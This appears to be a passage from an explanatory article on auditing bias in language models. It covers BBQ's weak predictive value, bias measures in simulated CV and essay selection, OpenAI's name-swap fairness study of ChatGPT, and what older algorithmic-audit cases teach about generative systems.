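BBQ is still widely used. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) chose it for the quality of its data, noting that researchers had found flaws in other datasets. But better questions may not make the scores more predictive of how models behave in real tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of bias about gender and occupations with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and English exercises. Across seven models, the test results were unrelated to bias in the writing, and choosing the model that seemed least biased on the short tests was no better than picking one at random.

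Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the study covered only one kind of bias. Still, the way chatbots are trained could plausibly explain the mismatch. Zajko (2025) observes that developers have trained them to affirm human equality when asked about marginalised groups. This behaviour may appear when a question names a group but not when a user requests a bedtime story.

Even a bias measure taken from the task itself can fail to predict gaps in selection rates. Cyberey and colleagues had ten language models score CVs and grade essays, then simulated choosing the top candidates. The difference between groups' average scores correlated strongly with the gap in their selection rates for essays (0.89) but barely for CVs (0.13). The researchers think the average worked badly for CVs because those scores were skewed and included more extreme values.

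A different measure correlated strongly with the selection gap in both tasks, at 0.86 for CVs and 0.94 for essays. It pairs each candidate in one group with each candidate in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the model prefers the second group's candidate from the share in which it prefers the first's. The correlation is probably high because the measure depends on the order of candidates rather than their average score, as does an employer's choice of the top few to interview.

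### Changing the user's name

A chatbot that has access to its user's name may answer differently because of it. *Hi, my name is Martha* tested earlier dialogue models for this in 2021. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested six OpenAI models for the same effect. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took about 1.1 million messages people had sent to ChatGPT, sorted them into 66 tasks, and generated new answers for users with different names.

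The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the answers. Each prompt contained two answers to the same message, without showing which user had received which, and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers then had to account for random variation in the chatbot's answers. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, 25% of pairs will give the woman education projects and the man engineering projects, and another 25% will do the opposite. Subtracting one share from the other gives a net rate of zero, which is correct because the name had no effect.

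For gender, every model's net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of messages. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. In GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from the chatbot's memory of past chats as when it came from a profile the user had written.

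GPT-4o's judgements matched human raters' well for gender (correlation 0.86) but poorly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34). The low rates are therefore better evidence about gender than about race. OpenAI was also testing its own products. Nobody else can repeat the analysis on the same private messages, although the company published instructions for running similar tests.

This test is closer to ordinary use than BBQ because it starts from real requests. But Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine how the differences affect people's lives. Like other correspondence experiments, the test changes only the name, so it will miss any bias against the way members of a group write or the topics they raise. It also measures fairness only towards the user. If a manager asks a chatbot to draft a reference for an employee, changing the manager's name will not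 show whether the employee got a fair letter.

### The older record as a yardstick

The older record can help in judging generative systems because it supplies methods that work and shows mistakes to avoid. OpenAI's test, for example, is a correspondence experiment with a chatbot in place of the employer. *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (2025), from the American think tank FPF, builds on a 2017 list of harms from automated decisions and adds the risks that generative AI increases.

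Several faults in the newer tests are also familiar from older cases. ROUGE served as a proxy for a summary's usefulness, much as the hospital algorithm used medical spending as a proxy for illness. Averaging over all chats would have hidden the higher rate in stories, just as pooling hid disparities at pymetrics. An auditor who knew those cases would have reason to check for both problems.

One argument against applying the older record to generative outputs is that it consists mostly of things auditors could count, such as callbacks, loans and arrests. Auditors who copy it may look for a decision to count even when the main harm is repeated, slightly demeaning descriptions. Hacker and colleagues argue that stigma and humiliation cannot be measured or remedied through the allocation of resources alone. A generator could draw equal numbers of male and female doctors and still make all the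 women young and cheerful. Similarly, in one of the older cases, welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected to being scored at all, however fair the model was.

Generative systems may be easier to scrutinise in one respect. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that they make choices about representation more visible, so a wider range of users can test and contest them. For example, anyone can see an insulting picture, while a rejected borrower rarely sees the credit model's score. Users are less able to spot a skew across thousands of pictures because each user sees only a few, so someone still has to collect and count them.

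The older measures are most useful when a generated text leads to a decision. An employer that uses CV summaries can record who gets an interview and calculate selection rates as before, without deciding what a perfect summary looks like. Without such a decision, the older methods can still show whether a difference between groups is due to chance, but people have to decide which portrayals are unfair.
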